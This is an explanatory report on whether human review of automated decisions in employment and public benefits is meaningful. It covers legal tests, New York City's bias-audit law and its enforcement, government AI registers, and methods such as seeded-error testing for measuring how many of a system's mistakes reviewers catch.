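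The law is stronger on proof. Once someone has shown that the employer used an automated system for the decision, the employer must demonstrate either that it didn't primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. However, only the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce them. An earlier version would have let workers sue for damages. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, so an employer that dismissed 100 people without a proper check might pay $50,000, less than the yearly salary of one reviewer in much of California. (A prosecutor can seek other remedies as well, including punitive damages.)

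### An informed and independent reviewer

The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights said in its report of 14 September 2026 that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop isn't enough (quoted in Crick, 2026, *Human rights in the loop*). The committee wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, rather than one simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers also need permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available.

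Independence is a useful addition because a manager with the authority to refuse a dismissal and all the relevant files may still have a bonus that depends on her team's productivity score. None of the regulators' definitions above covers such a conflict of interest. But the committee's standard is hard to meet literally, since anyone who sees a recommendation before deciding may be influenced by it. An employer could get closer by having the reviewer record a judgement before seeing the output.

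The committee also found that people may not know AI contributed to a decision and lack effective ways to challenge it. *AI & Human Rights* (Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor, 2026) mentions the committee's example of workplace monitoring that leads to unsubstantiated disciplinary action. The committee recommended a new AI law and stronger safeguards for automated decisions. The ICO had told it that the challenges AI poses to privacy and data protection were not "insurmountable under the current legislation", according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*. The government's reply was due by 14 November 2026, and according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*, the deadline passed with no commitments.

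### A dismissal approved in two minutes

In an invented example, a warehouse company uses a supplier's software to score its workers. The software recommends dismissing a woman because her scanner was idle for five hours in a week. The maintenance log shows that the scanner was being repaired for three of those hours. Her manager has been trained on the software and has the authority to reject its recommendations. He looks at the idle time on his screen, doesn't open the log or speak to her, and approves the dismissal after two minutes. He has approved 97 of the last 100 recommendations.

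| Test | What it looks for | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| SCHUFA | Whether the score practically settles the outcome | Automated, since he almost always follows it |
| Amsterdam Court of Appeal | Proof from the company that the review was more than symbolic | Automated |
| *Loomis*, by analogy | Written warnings, and reasons that hold without the score | Fails, but the company could fix this with a standard form |
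| European guidelines | Authority, competence and all the relevant data | Automated, because he ignored the log |
| UK Act and ICO | Meaningful involvement in her case | Probably automated |
| California's privacy regulations | Understanding, analysis of other relevant information, authority | Probably automated |
| SB 947 | Corroboration, possibly from the same data | Possibly a valid review |
| Joint Committee | An informed and independent reviewer | Not meaningful, but this isn't law |

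The review is most likely to pass under SB 947, because the manager looked at data behind the recommendation. A strict Labor Commissioner could still find that glancing at a number doesn't corroborate it. The law defines neither "corroborate" nor "primarily", so the outcome may depend on the first few cases.

The tests that the manager's review fails don't all help the worker equally. In the EU, the company would need an exception to Article 22, and it would have trouble arguing that automatic dismissal was necessary for her contract. In the UK, it could probably dismiss her automatically if it told her and let her contest the decision. The chance to contest it might help her, because she knows about the broken scanner and the manager doesn't.

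Now suppose the manager takes half an hour, speaks to her and opens the maintenance log, but misreads the date of the repair and approves the dismissal. His review would now pass most of the tests, and she would still lose her job because of a false record. The only exception is SCHUFA, under which the score might still count as the decision because he follows nearly every recommendation, but that would be true even if all 97 had been correct.

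### Procedure or effect?

These tests are therefore mostly about procedure. SCHUFA considers how the score affects decisions, not how review affects errors. Verfassungsblog (2025) asks what makes human intervention legitimate, and whether it is "largely symbolic with little corrective power". The tests rule out the most obvious cases of symbolic review, such as an employee who applies every output unread, but they don't distinguish careful reviewers who catch errors from those who miss them.

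Courts have good reasons to judge a review by its procedure. A judge usually hears one person's case, which can't show how many errors a reviewer catches, but she can find out whether the reviewer had the log and opened it. Procedural rules also let employers know in advance what to do, while requiring every review to reach the right answer would punish reasonable mistakes. Other areas of law can deal with some of these mistakes. A British employment tribunal, for instance, can consider whether an employer investigated reasonably before dismissing someone, but most Californian employees work "at will" and generally have no such claim.

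A regulator can examine the effects of review better than a court can, because it can ask for a thousand cases instead of one. The definitions of a real review allow regulators to do this but don't require it. An authority could, for example, decide that a reviewer who misses nearly every planted error lacks the "competence" that the European guidelines require.

### What the worker could prove

The dismissed worker knows that her scanner was broken, but she doesn't know the facts that would help her most, which are that her manager spent two minutes on the review and approved 97 of 100 recommendations.

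In the EU she can request her own personal data however the decision was made. Her right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" expressly covers automated decisions, so the company may refuse by saying that a manager decided. She then has to show that the manager's review was a formality before she can get the information that might prove it. Under SCHUFA, she can ask the supplier if its score played the determining role. The CJEU also noted that an organisation must be able to show that it complies with the GDPR's principles, and the Amsterdam ruling shows what can happen when it can't.

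If she does establish that the decision was automated, the later judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) strengthens her position. The CJEU held that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a bare formula isn't enough. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the two interests. The explanation could reveal that idle time decided her score, but probably not how long her manager spent reviewing it.

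In California, the employer will have to tell her that it relied primarily on an automated system and that a human corroborated the output, but the notice doesn't have to name the evidence the reviewer used. If the description of her data lists the five idle hours, she can at least point to the repair and complain to the Labor Commissioner, who can investigate. She would depend on the Commissioner to take up her case.

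Workers who complain together can show a pattern that none of them could show alone. The case that led to Uber's fine began with a complaint that a French human rights association filed in 2020 for more than 170 drivers, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement from CNIL, the French data protection authority. The Dutch authority announced the fine six years later.

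## Do impact assessments, audits and disclosure rules work better?

The Uber drivers who complained together could show a pattern, but only after many of them had lost their accounts. Some laws make organisations look for such patterns before anyone complains. They may require an organisation to write an impact assessment, which sets out a system's expected harms and the measures against them. They may also require it to hire an outside auditor or publish a description of the system.

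These safeguards can find problems that a caseworker can't. In Wilson and colleagues' hiring experiment, for example, anyone who counted the recommendations by race would have found the bias. But such a count helps only if somebody checks it and has to act on the results.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City was the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Its Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers certain automated tools employers use to choose people for jobs or promotions. An employer must have an independent auditor test the tool every year, post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The city can fine employers up to $1,500 per violation per day, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), so a violation that lasted a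 year could cost up to $547,500.

The auditor calculates the share of each sex and racial group that the tool selects, then divides each share by that of the most selected group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with 100 male and 100 female applicants. If 50 men and 40 women advance, the selection rates are 50% and 40%, so the "impact ratio" is 1 for men and 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 for women. US federal agencies have generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule.

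If only 30 women advanced, the ratio would be 0.6. The employer would have to publish that figure but could keep using the tool, because Local Law 144 sets no minimum. According to National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*, the city's guidance confirms that employers don't have to act on the results. Other laws against discrimination still apply, so a rejected applicant might use the figure in a lawsuit.

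The ratio doesn't measure whether a tool picks good candidates either. A tool that chose applicants at random would usually score close to 1 if the groups were large. The same kind of audit of the benefits agency's software would show whether it flags women more often than men, but not that five in six of the people it flags are honest.

### The employer decides whether the law applies

Local Law 144 covers a tool only if it "substantially assists" or replaces human discretion. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including its own staff's.

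Suppose two employers rent the same scoring software. The first gives the score a weight of 40%, and the interview and work experience 30% each, so it needs an audit. The second gives the score 30%, and the interview and work experience 35% each, so it doesn't. Applicants and researchers can't see these weights. As with the word "solely" in the GDPR, an employer can avoid the audit by describing the human part of its process as large enough.

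In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tested how much the public could learn under these rules. In autumn 2023, they had 155 Cornell University students search for audits and notices from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined applicant might. Most of the employers hire Cornell graduates, so the sample leans towards professional jobs.

| | Employers | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
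|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Wright and colleagues explain that the 95% of employers without a visible audit did not necessarily break the law. An employer might not use such a tool at all, might have decided that the law doesn't cover its use, or might still be looking for an auditor. It might also have an audit that it chose not to post, or posted where nobody can find it. They call this "null compliance", because outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't tell which of the others are violating the law.

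They also wrote to the employers, and 26 replied. Of these, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Another said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City. The law may have caused that change, but the reply doesn't show whether the people who replaced the tool treated applicants more fairly. One employer published an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that the law didn't cover its tool.

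Employers also have a reason to withhold bad results. Of the 386 impact ratios Wright and colleagues collected, only nine were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. But auditors interviewed for a companion study by Groves and colleagues said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall short of that threshold. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to post the results. A lawyer might well advise this, since posting a low ratio gives applicants evidence for a lawsuit, while an employer that posts nothing risks a fine only if the agency notices.

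### What the published audits measured

Gerchick and colleagues later gathered every audit they could find up to early November 2024, 116 audits in 44 reports. In 53% of these audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This is a share of audits, so it can't be compared directly with the earlier study's nine ratios in 386. Reports in that study averaged about 30 ratios each, and a single low ratio is enough to put an audit among the 53%. The later sample was also larger. Still, some employers do publish unfavourable figures.

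Many favourable figures are uncertain because auditors often don't know applicants' sex or race. This information was missing for at least some applicants in 83% of the audits, and for more than half of them in a few. The law lets auditors leave these applicants out of the calculation as long as they report how many there were.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much the missing applicants could change the selection rate. Suppose the tool selected *s* of *n* women, and the sex of another *x* applicants is unknown. If all *x* were women, the true selection rate for women would be between *s*/(*n* + *x*), if the tool selected none of them, and (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*), if it selected them all. In the earlier example, 40 of 100 women advanced. With another 20 applicants of unknown sex, the women's rate could be from 40/120 = 33% to 60/120 = 50%. If the men's rate is still 50%, the women's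 ratio is between 0.67 and 1, so there could be a clear disparity or none when the published ratio is 0.8.

Calculated this way, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that this is a worst case, because the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the rest, the figure fell to 28%.

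The required measure can also miss disparities that depend on how an employer uses a tool. For tools that score applicants, auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each are above the median. The ratio of the two shares is 1, which indicates no disparity. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and these are 15 men and 5 women, the selection rates are 15% and 5% and the ratio is 0.33. The audit would be accurate but would miss the disparity in who got an interview.

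Some audits may not have covered the employer's applicants at all. The rules allow auditors to pool data from several employers that use the same tool, and to use "test data" when there isn't enough real data. About 16% of the reports used test data, and one used scores from a random number generator. Random scores favour no group except by chance, so such an audit would tend to clear any tool, however biased. One auditor gave tools a "pass" even though it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor failed a tool on anything.

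Much of this is legal. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the city's rules leave the auditor to decide how to access the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An auditor may leave out data from certain periods if the published summary discloses this. A strict auditor could use that freedom to investigate properly, but the employer chooses and pays the auditor.

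### How the city enforced the law

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits government bodies, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective". The Comptroller's staff had called the city's 311 hotline with questions about hiring tools, and 75% of these test calls never reached the department. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, a blog article by Timko and Schmidt from a consulting firm that produces these bias audits, reports that one test caller was told to complain to the employer. The very low number of complaints the department received was therefore poor evidence that employers were obeying the law.

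The department had also checked 32 companies that had published audits, and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and how employers had posted the results. The Comptroller didn't prove these violations, but the department had largely ignored its own investigation procedures and had rarely asked the city's technology office for the expert help it had arranged.

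Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that it may do so and rarely does. The department cited its limited resources and saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and partly accepted another, promising to route complaints properly, review audits more thoroughly and ask for demonstrations of the tools. It refused to study why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, and it wouldn't commit to investigating all the potential violations. These refusals matter most to applicants, who generally can't tell whether they have grounds for a complaint.

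Enforcement may now become stricter. Sam Levine, who became commissioner in 2026, said the city would regulate AI partly by enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). His department has more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division. The law firm WilmerHale's warning to clients, *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools, though most of the department initiatives it describes are about prices, subscriptions and customer service.

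Other states haven't copied the audit requirement. Connecticut's new law, which borrows from New York's and takes effect in October 2027, requires notices to applicants and employees instead of bias audits, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). Colorado passed a law in 2024 that would have required risk assessments of hiring systems. National Law Review's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026) reports that the state repealed it in May 2026, before it took effect, and replaced it with more limited duties. A notice is cheaper than an audit and harder to manipulate, but a rejected applicant learns from it only that software was involved.

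### Public registers in Canada and the UK

Governments have set themselves similar duties. Canadian federal departments fill in and publish their own impact assessments. A system rated at the lowest impact level doesn't need a peer review, so nobody outside the department has to confirm the answers.

The published assessments have the same gap as the New York audits. A reader who finds no assessment can't tell whether the department has no such system, considers its system outside the directive or has ignored the rule. Measuring compliance would require a separate list of the systems in use.

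The UK has been building a list of that kind. Its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard asks public bodies to publish a record for each algorithmic tool that meets certain criteria. The standard was voluntary at first, but in February 2024 the government announced that it would become compulsory for central departments. The government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) then set out which organisations and tools the duty covers. Other public bodies are only encouraged to take part. The guidance for public sector bodies lets them withhold information that could, for example, help people game a process, prejudice law enforcement or damage someone's commercial interests.

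The register grew slowly at first. Open Government Partnership's *United Kingdom digital governance story* counted 59 systems on it and quoted an official's view that a mandate alone doesn't produce immediate action. The government then promised to publish, by the end of 2025, records for all the relevant tools that departments had identified by March of that year. OECD's *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* reports that the government met this target and that the register had grown to 125 records. A fixed list and a deadline probably helped, since officials could see which records were still missing. But the target left out the public bodies attached to each department and any tools that departments hadn't identified.

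Some published records protect people more than others, so counting them doesn't measure protection. In *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025), the government cites records for a tool that picks which vehicle-testing garages to inspect and for the supercomputer that the Met Office uses for weather forecasts. The record of the inspection tool might help a garage owner who thinks the inspectors have singled her out, but it is hard to imagine who would need to contest the use of the supercomputer.

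The Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* reports that in March 2026 the government evaluated how well the records increase public understanding of its tools and trust in them. Understanding is sensible to test, but trust is a riskier goal because a well-written record could raise trust in a tool that is often wrong.

Requiring agencies to publish information may achieve little if nobody checks its quality. Australian government agencies have had to publish statements about their use of AI since February 2025. A year later, researchers led from the University of Sydney found that many of these statements were hard to find or uninformative (ADM+S Centre, *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds*, 2026).

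### A deadline for US federal agencies

The United States went further than the UK by telling its agencies to stop using systems that don't comply. In April 2025, memorandum M-25-21 from the White House's Office of Management and Budget directed agencies to apply minimum practices to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI that could significantly affect the public. These practices include testing before deployment, an impact assessment, human oversight with training, and a way for people to appeal, according to the National Law Review. Agencies had 365 days to document that they complied, and they must publish any waivers, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*.

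The AI risk management deadline for federal agencies passed on 3 April 2026. The news site FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done and compared their answers with the AI inventories they have to publish (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*).

| Agency | What FedScoop found |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in all nine compliance fields for 90 high-impact uses; moved four others back to pre-deployment or retired them |
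| NASA | Said its one high-impact use had the proper guardrails; its inventory listed monitoring as in progress and the independent review as incomplete |
| State | Retired one high-impact use; gave no information about appeals for the other two |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified one system as not high-impact; its one deployed high-impact use didn't yet meet every requirement |
| Energy | Reclassified both of its deployed high-impact uses |
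| Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce, Transportation | Had posted no updated inventory and didn't reply |

Some agencies seem to have changed which systems they use. The Department of Labor told FedScoop that it had paused or dropped every use that fell short of the standards, and Veterans Affairs withdrew four. No one has shown that New York's employers did as much, though FedScoop doesn't report what was wrong with the withdrawn systems or whether they had harmed anyone.

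The reclassified systems are harder to judge. An agency that relabels a system as not high-impact no longer has to apply the minimum practices to it, which gives the agency a motive to relabel. But the Department of Energy's two systems included Microsoft's Copilot assistant for office software, which may never have belonged in the high-impact category. An outsider would need the agency's reasons as well as the new label to tell whether it was correcting a mistake or avoiding the requirements.

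The completed fields don't prove much about the quality of oversight either. Veterans Affairs uses some of its 90 systems to help review the results of breast exams and colonoscopies. An entry can record that a doctor has been trained on such a system, but not how many of the tumours missed by the system the doctor catches.

Some of the agencies with the most power over people disclosed the least. Homeland Security uses an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people during law enforcement operations and identify them by biometric matching. A wrong match could do serious harm, but the department had published no update on its safeguards. It had been working under a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days, but Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop that this was no excuse, since the department had known the deadline was coming. Quinn Anex-Ries, a policy analyst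 at the Center for Democracy & Technology, added that agencies had been working on largely similar rules since March 2024.

The memorandum tells agencies to stop non-compliant uses, but each agency decides which of its own uses are high-impact and reports on whether they comply. New York City similarly relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use, and a state audit criticised it for doing so (City & State, August 2026).

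### Companies that build the most advanced AI

The developers of the most capable AI systems have mostly written their own safety policies, which set out the tests they will run and the precautions they will take. A company can keep such a policy ahead of the law, but it can also rewrite it when it becomes inconvenient. In February 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. A later check of whether the company was following its policy would not have covered that pledge.

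Illinois's SB 315 leaves less of this to the companies by requiring annual independent audits from 2028. New York's experience suggests that the audits' value will depend on whether auditors can access the systems and the company's internal records, whether the company can lower the standard by editing its own policy, and whether anyone acts on a bad result. If the audit only compares a company's conduct with its own promises, a developer that promises little could pass easily.

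Auditing is also part of the accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026, which covers internal controls and external auditors. But the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. A company that signed it and never hired an auditor would pay no fine, though it might face embarrassment, which can hurt a firm that needs the trust of customers and investors.

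### What a public record makes possible

The best argument for these documents is that other people can use them later. An audit that changes nothing when an employer posts it may still help a journalist, a court or a tougher regulator. It may also reveal the regulator's own failings, as happened in New York.

The 32 companies that the city's department checked came from lists that researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled from published audits. Because the audits were public, the Comptroller's staff could check the same companies again. They found 17 potential violations where the department had found one, and the department had to promise changes. Without the published audits, the department could have said that it had found almost nothing, and nobody could easily have contradicted it. FedScoop used the federal inventories in a similar way when it noticed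 that NASA's entry didn't match its spokesperson's assurance.

This has held the department accountable, but so far not the employers, and there is no evidence yet that it has given any rejected applicant a fairer hearing. The method also exposes the wrong companies. The Comptroller could examine these 32 closely because they had posted something, but had no documents to criticise from employers that ignored the law entirely.

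The courts could make audit records more useful. In December 2025 New York State wrote into its human rights law that a practice can be discriminatory because of its effects, even if nobody intended them. A published ratio of 0.6 could support a discrimination claim, so an employer that keeps using the tool takes a bigger legal risk than before. This may persuade some employers to fix their tools and others not to publish, especially if they expect a smaller penalty for a missing audit than for a bad one. Federal pressure has weakened because President Trump told agencies in April 2025 to give claims based on effects low priority.

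Published audits can also disappear. Gerchick and colleagues noticed that employers and auditors often posted each new audit at the same web address as the previous year's, which erased the older one. One employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, and it is still available only because other people had saved a copy. The employer may have stopped using the tool, but it didn't reply when Wright and colleagues asked. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers send every audit to the enforcement agency, which would publish them in one place and keep the old versions. This would be cheap and would save researchers hundreds of hours of searching. It would not reveal which employers have decided that the law doesn't apply to them, unless employers also had to register their tools and explain that decision.

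## What gives a review step corrective power, and how can a regulator tell?

Even a complete public collection of audits wouldn't show whether human reviewers catch a system's mistakes. A regulator visiting the benefits agency would want to know how many of the 495 wrong flags the caseworker overrides, and what would help her override more of them without also clearing frauds. Researchers have made several proposals but disagree about where to begin.

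### Start with the software, the person or the role?

Green would require an agency to justify using the software at all before there is anything to review. He would ban some uses, such as police facial recognition, however accurate the software was. For other uses, he asks how much individual judgement the decision needs and how far rigorous, open testing has shown the software to be trustworthy. If a decision needs much judgement and the software is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. If it needs little and the software is trustworthy, the software can do most of the work. In the mixed cases, people should decide alone unless research shows that the software improves their decisions.

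The benefits agency's case is probably mixed, because comparing income with a rule takes fairly little judgement, but software whose flags are wrong five times in six isn't very trustworthy. Under Green's proposal, the agency would first run cheap experiments with members of the public to find out where people make mistakes, and then test its own caseworkers. It could use the software only if the caseworkers made better decisions with the flags than without them and could catch the wrong flags. The public or an elected body would also have to approve the agency's report. One of Green's models is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval for surveillance technology.

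*Humans in the Loop* (2025), a Center for Democracy & Technology report on US public benefits, similarly says that the most effective way to limit harm is to ask whether an algorithm is appropriate.

Sterz and colleagues say a reviewer needs knowledge, causal power, self-control and fitting intentions. They argue that anyone with the first three is morally responsible for averting the risk, so a caseworker who never had access to payslips isn't responsible for missing what they would have shown. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports a drone oversight experiment in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between themselves and the crash. This fits Sterz and colleagues' view, but it is a finding about how participants felt and doesn't show that people with a real choice catch more errors.

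Green doubts that good conditions can solve the problem. He argues that agencies adopt software because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check it, which can be harder than making the prediction themselves. This objection is weaker when the reviewer has information that the software lacks, as the Allegheny screeners did. Green also objects that even a perfect reviewer would leave an unjust system in place, and that her success would make the system harder to oppose.

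Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop* (an article with the same title as CDT's report), warn lawmakers against the "MABA-MABA trap" of expecting a person and a machine together to have the strengths of both. The name comes from lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at", which go back to a 1951 report on air traffic control. Combining the two creates a new system with problems of its own, such as software that works too fast for anyone to use their judgement. Crootof and colleagues therefore want lawmakers to choose the role a person should play and regulate the whole system. A caseworker meant to correct errors needs to see payslips, while one meant to explain decisions to claimants may mainly need time and tact.

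One person's roles can also conflict. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a manager who must invite only the best candidates and also guard against unfair rankings. Baum and Laux add that someone can be both a gate and a switch, which they treat as a design problem. A caseworker who decides on every flag and must also report when the software is getting worse may be reporting on her own decisions.

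Laux has separately proposed building distrust into institutions, as democracies do with elections and courts. The EDPS lists his six principles: organisations should justify their systems, rotate people in supervisory roles, involve more than one person in decisions, keep each institution's mandate narrow, let people go to court, and publish how their oversight works, including how it performed in tests. An agency that rotates its supervisors could lose the expertise that Sterz and colleagues value. In the mammography study, experience helped radiologists resist wrong suggestions, so it seems better to rotate auditors than caseworkers.

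These proposals are mostly compatible, so an agency could follow Green before it buys the software and follow Sterz and colleagues afterwards. The sharpest disagreement is over what to assume when nobody has tested the reviewers. Green would assume that review doesn't work until the agency proves otherwise, while most existing laws assume that it does.

### Measures that might help

Once the software is in place, the organisation using it controls most of what could help the reviewer. *Automation bias in the AI Act* therefore criticises the Act for focusing on providers and so neglecting design and context as causes of automation bias.

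The best-tested measure is to have reviewers judge the case before they see the system's output. A high risk score can anchor reviewers, making them notice whatever fits it. In an experiment with 199 online participants, *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three ways of slowing people down, including asking for their decision first and making them wait for the recommendation. Participants relied less on wrong advice under these designs than when they simply saw the advice with an explanation, but they liked the most effective designs least.

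An experiment with professionals was less encouraging. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the tool's answer agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. They seem to have become more resistant to its advice but no better at telling good advice from bad. That resistance might still help the benefits agency, where most flags are wrong, but it could do harm with a very accurate system.

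The benefits agency would also have trouble hiding the software's output from the caseworker, because she sees only the claims it has flagged. The agency could mix in 590 unflagged claims, but this would double her work and on average find less than one of the five missed frauds. But recording her first judgement before she sees the risk score would also let the agency measure how much the score sways her, by counting how often she first thinks a claim is honest and then changes her mind.

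Caseload limits have less experimental support, although the EDPS cites research suggesting that time pressure worsens automation bias. Such limits have a legal precedent in the United States, where federal rules let a laboratory technician examine at most 100 cervical smear slides in 24 hours. This prevents the most extreme haste, but a technician can still miss abnormal cells while working within the limit.

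Accepting an output should probably also take as much work as rejecting it, so that nobody accepts one to avoid paperwork. But Green lists written justifications and supervisors' approval among the measures that researchers still need to evaluate. Allegheny's screeners needed a supervisor's approval to override mandatory labels and still overrode a third of them, though they might have overridden more without that requirement. The benefits agency could test how paperwork affects decisions by randomly giving caseworkers different forms. To collect reasons with less paperwork, it could require them for a random tenth of all decisions. For 590 flags, writing those reasons would take about five hours in total, at five minutes each.

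A second reviewer helps only by catching mistakes the first one misses. If two caseworkers each catch 40% of the wrong flags independently, and either can clear a flag, together they catch 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 64%. If both miss the same ones, they still catch only 40%. The EDPS recommends that the two work without seeing each other's decisions where independence matters most. But in a simulated flight task, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000) found that pairs were just as likely as individuals to follow wrong instructions from the computer. Training about automation bias reduced those errors but didn't help people notice events the computer failed to announce.

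Each reviewer may also leave the work to the other. Gaube and colleagues found this risk when they applied their template for documenting oversight to a hiring system with two designated overseers.

Organisations can instead select cases for closer review. The strongest evidence comes from breast cancer screening. In the Swedish MASAI trial (Hernström et al., 2025), about 106,000 women had either standard screening by two radiologists or screening with AI, which sent the riskiest mammograms to two radiologists and the rest to one. Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings and found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the standard group. The AI also marked suspicious areas on the images, so the trial can't show how much the sorting contributed to the higher detection rate.

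Every mammogram in that trial still had at least one human reader. A benefits agency that let software approve most flags for automatic action would be taking a bigger risk, because mistakes could go unnoticed in the cases nobody reads. It should therefore also review a random sample of those cases.

### Planting known errors

Airports test their reviewers. Security screeners look at X-ray images of bags for hours and almost never see a bomb. Threat Image Projection software inserts fictional weapons into the images at unpredictable moments. The screener must respond as if they were real, and is told immediately afterward whether she caught them. The European Data Protection Supervisor recommends the technique for keeping people alert when they oversee automated decisions. It can also measure their performance, because whoever plants an error knows the right answer.

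This is called seeded-error testing. At the benefits agency, a tester could take 20 old cases in which the software flagged claimants whose payslips later proved them honest, change the names and dates, and mix the cases in with the 590 new flags. The caseworker would handle them like any others, and the tester would remove them before they affected anyone's payment or record.

Suppose she overrides 8 of the 20, a catch rate of 40%. With so few cases, luck matters a lot, so the tester should also report a range. One common method is the Wilson interval. If *p* is the share caught, *n* is the number of planted errors and *z* is 1.96, the 95% interval is

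[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

If a reviewer catches 8 out of 20, the interval for her catch rate is (0.496 ± 0.235)/1.192, or about 22% to 61%. If she catches 80 out of 200, the rate is still 40% but the interval narrows to about 33% to 47%.

The number of wrong flags planted in a test matters if the law requires reviewers to catch, for example, 60% of them. Catching 8 out of 20 is consistent with a true rate of 60%, but catching 80 out of 200 rules it out. To reach 200, an agency with one caseworker could plant 20 wrong flags in each of ten batches. An agency with ten caseworkers could give each of them 20, which would produce a fairly precise rate for the review step as a whole but not for any one caseworker.

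A small test is enough to show that a review step is failing when the result is very poor. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover testers from the US Department of Homeland Security got mock weapons and explosives past airport security in 67 of 70 attempts. That is a detection rate of 4%, with a confidence interval of about 1% to 12%. The department reassigned the acting head of the agency responsible for the screening.

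### Why this says more than an override rate

A tester can plant errors to measure how many a caseworker catches, which the override rate doesn't show. The tester should also plant correct flags, to identify anyone who clears every flag. The table gives results for four invented caseworkers.

| Caseworker | Wrong flags overridden, out of 200 | Correct flags overridden, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Confirms everything | 0 | 0 |
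| Overrides 40% at random | 80 | 80 |
| Can tell flags apart but is reluctant to override | 80 | 20 |
| Overrides everything | 200 | 200 |

Two of the reviewers catch 40% of the planted errors, but one overrides at random and only the other, the reluctant caseworker, is exercising any judgement. In signal detection terms, she has a sensitivity of about 1 and a high criterion, which means she has some ability to tell errors from correct outputs but overrides only when the evidence seems strong. Making overrides easier would probably help her more than training would. The reviewer who overrides at random needs better information or reassignment to other work.

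If the planted cases resemble the real ones, the reluctant caseworker also catches about 40% of the 495 real errors. That is about 198 people, or between 166 and 232 given the interval, and the rest wrongly lose their money.

The agency can also estimate how often its software is wrong. Suppose she overrides 35% of the real flags. If *e* is the share of real flags that are wrong, then 0.35 = 0.40*e* + 0.10(1 − *e*), so *e* is 0.25/0.30, or 83%. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The estimate is rough, because if her true catch rate were 47% rather than 40%, *e* would be only 68%. But with either figure, an agency that believed most of its flags were right would have reason to doubt it.

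### Design and operation

A regulator can't tell from a bad result alone why the review failed. Auditors ask separately whether a control could work as designed and whether it worked in practice. A legal commentary on Mondaq applies this distinction to AI.

An auditor could test the design by following one wrong flag through the agency. If the software treated a month of overtime as a year's income, for example, the auditor would check whether the caseworker can see that mistake, get payslips, and clear the flag without her manager's approval. If she can't do all three, working harder won't help her correct the error.

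To test how the review works in practice, the auditor would sample decisions from the whole year. The auditor might find that the caseworker obtained payslips in January but stopped in June, when the backlog doubled. The design would then be sound, but the agency would need more staff or fewer flags. Auditors of technology companies already issue "Type 1" reports, which cover the design of controls on a particular date, and "Type 2" reports, which also cover how the controls operated over a period.

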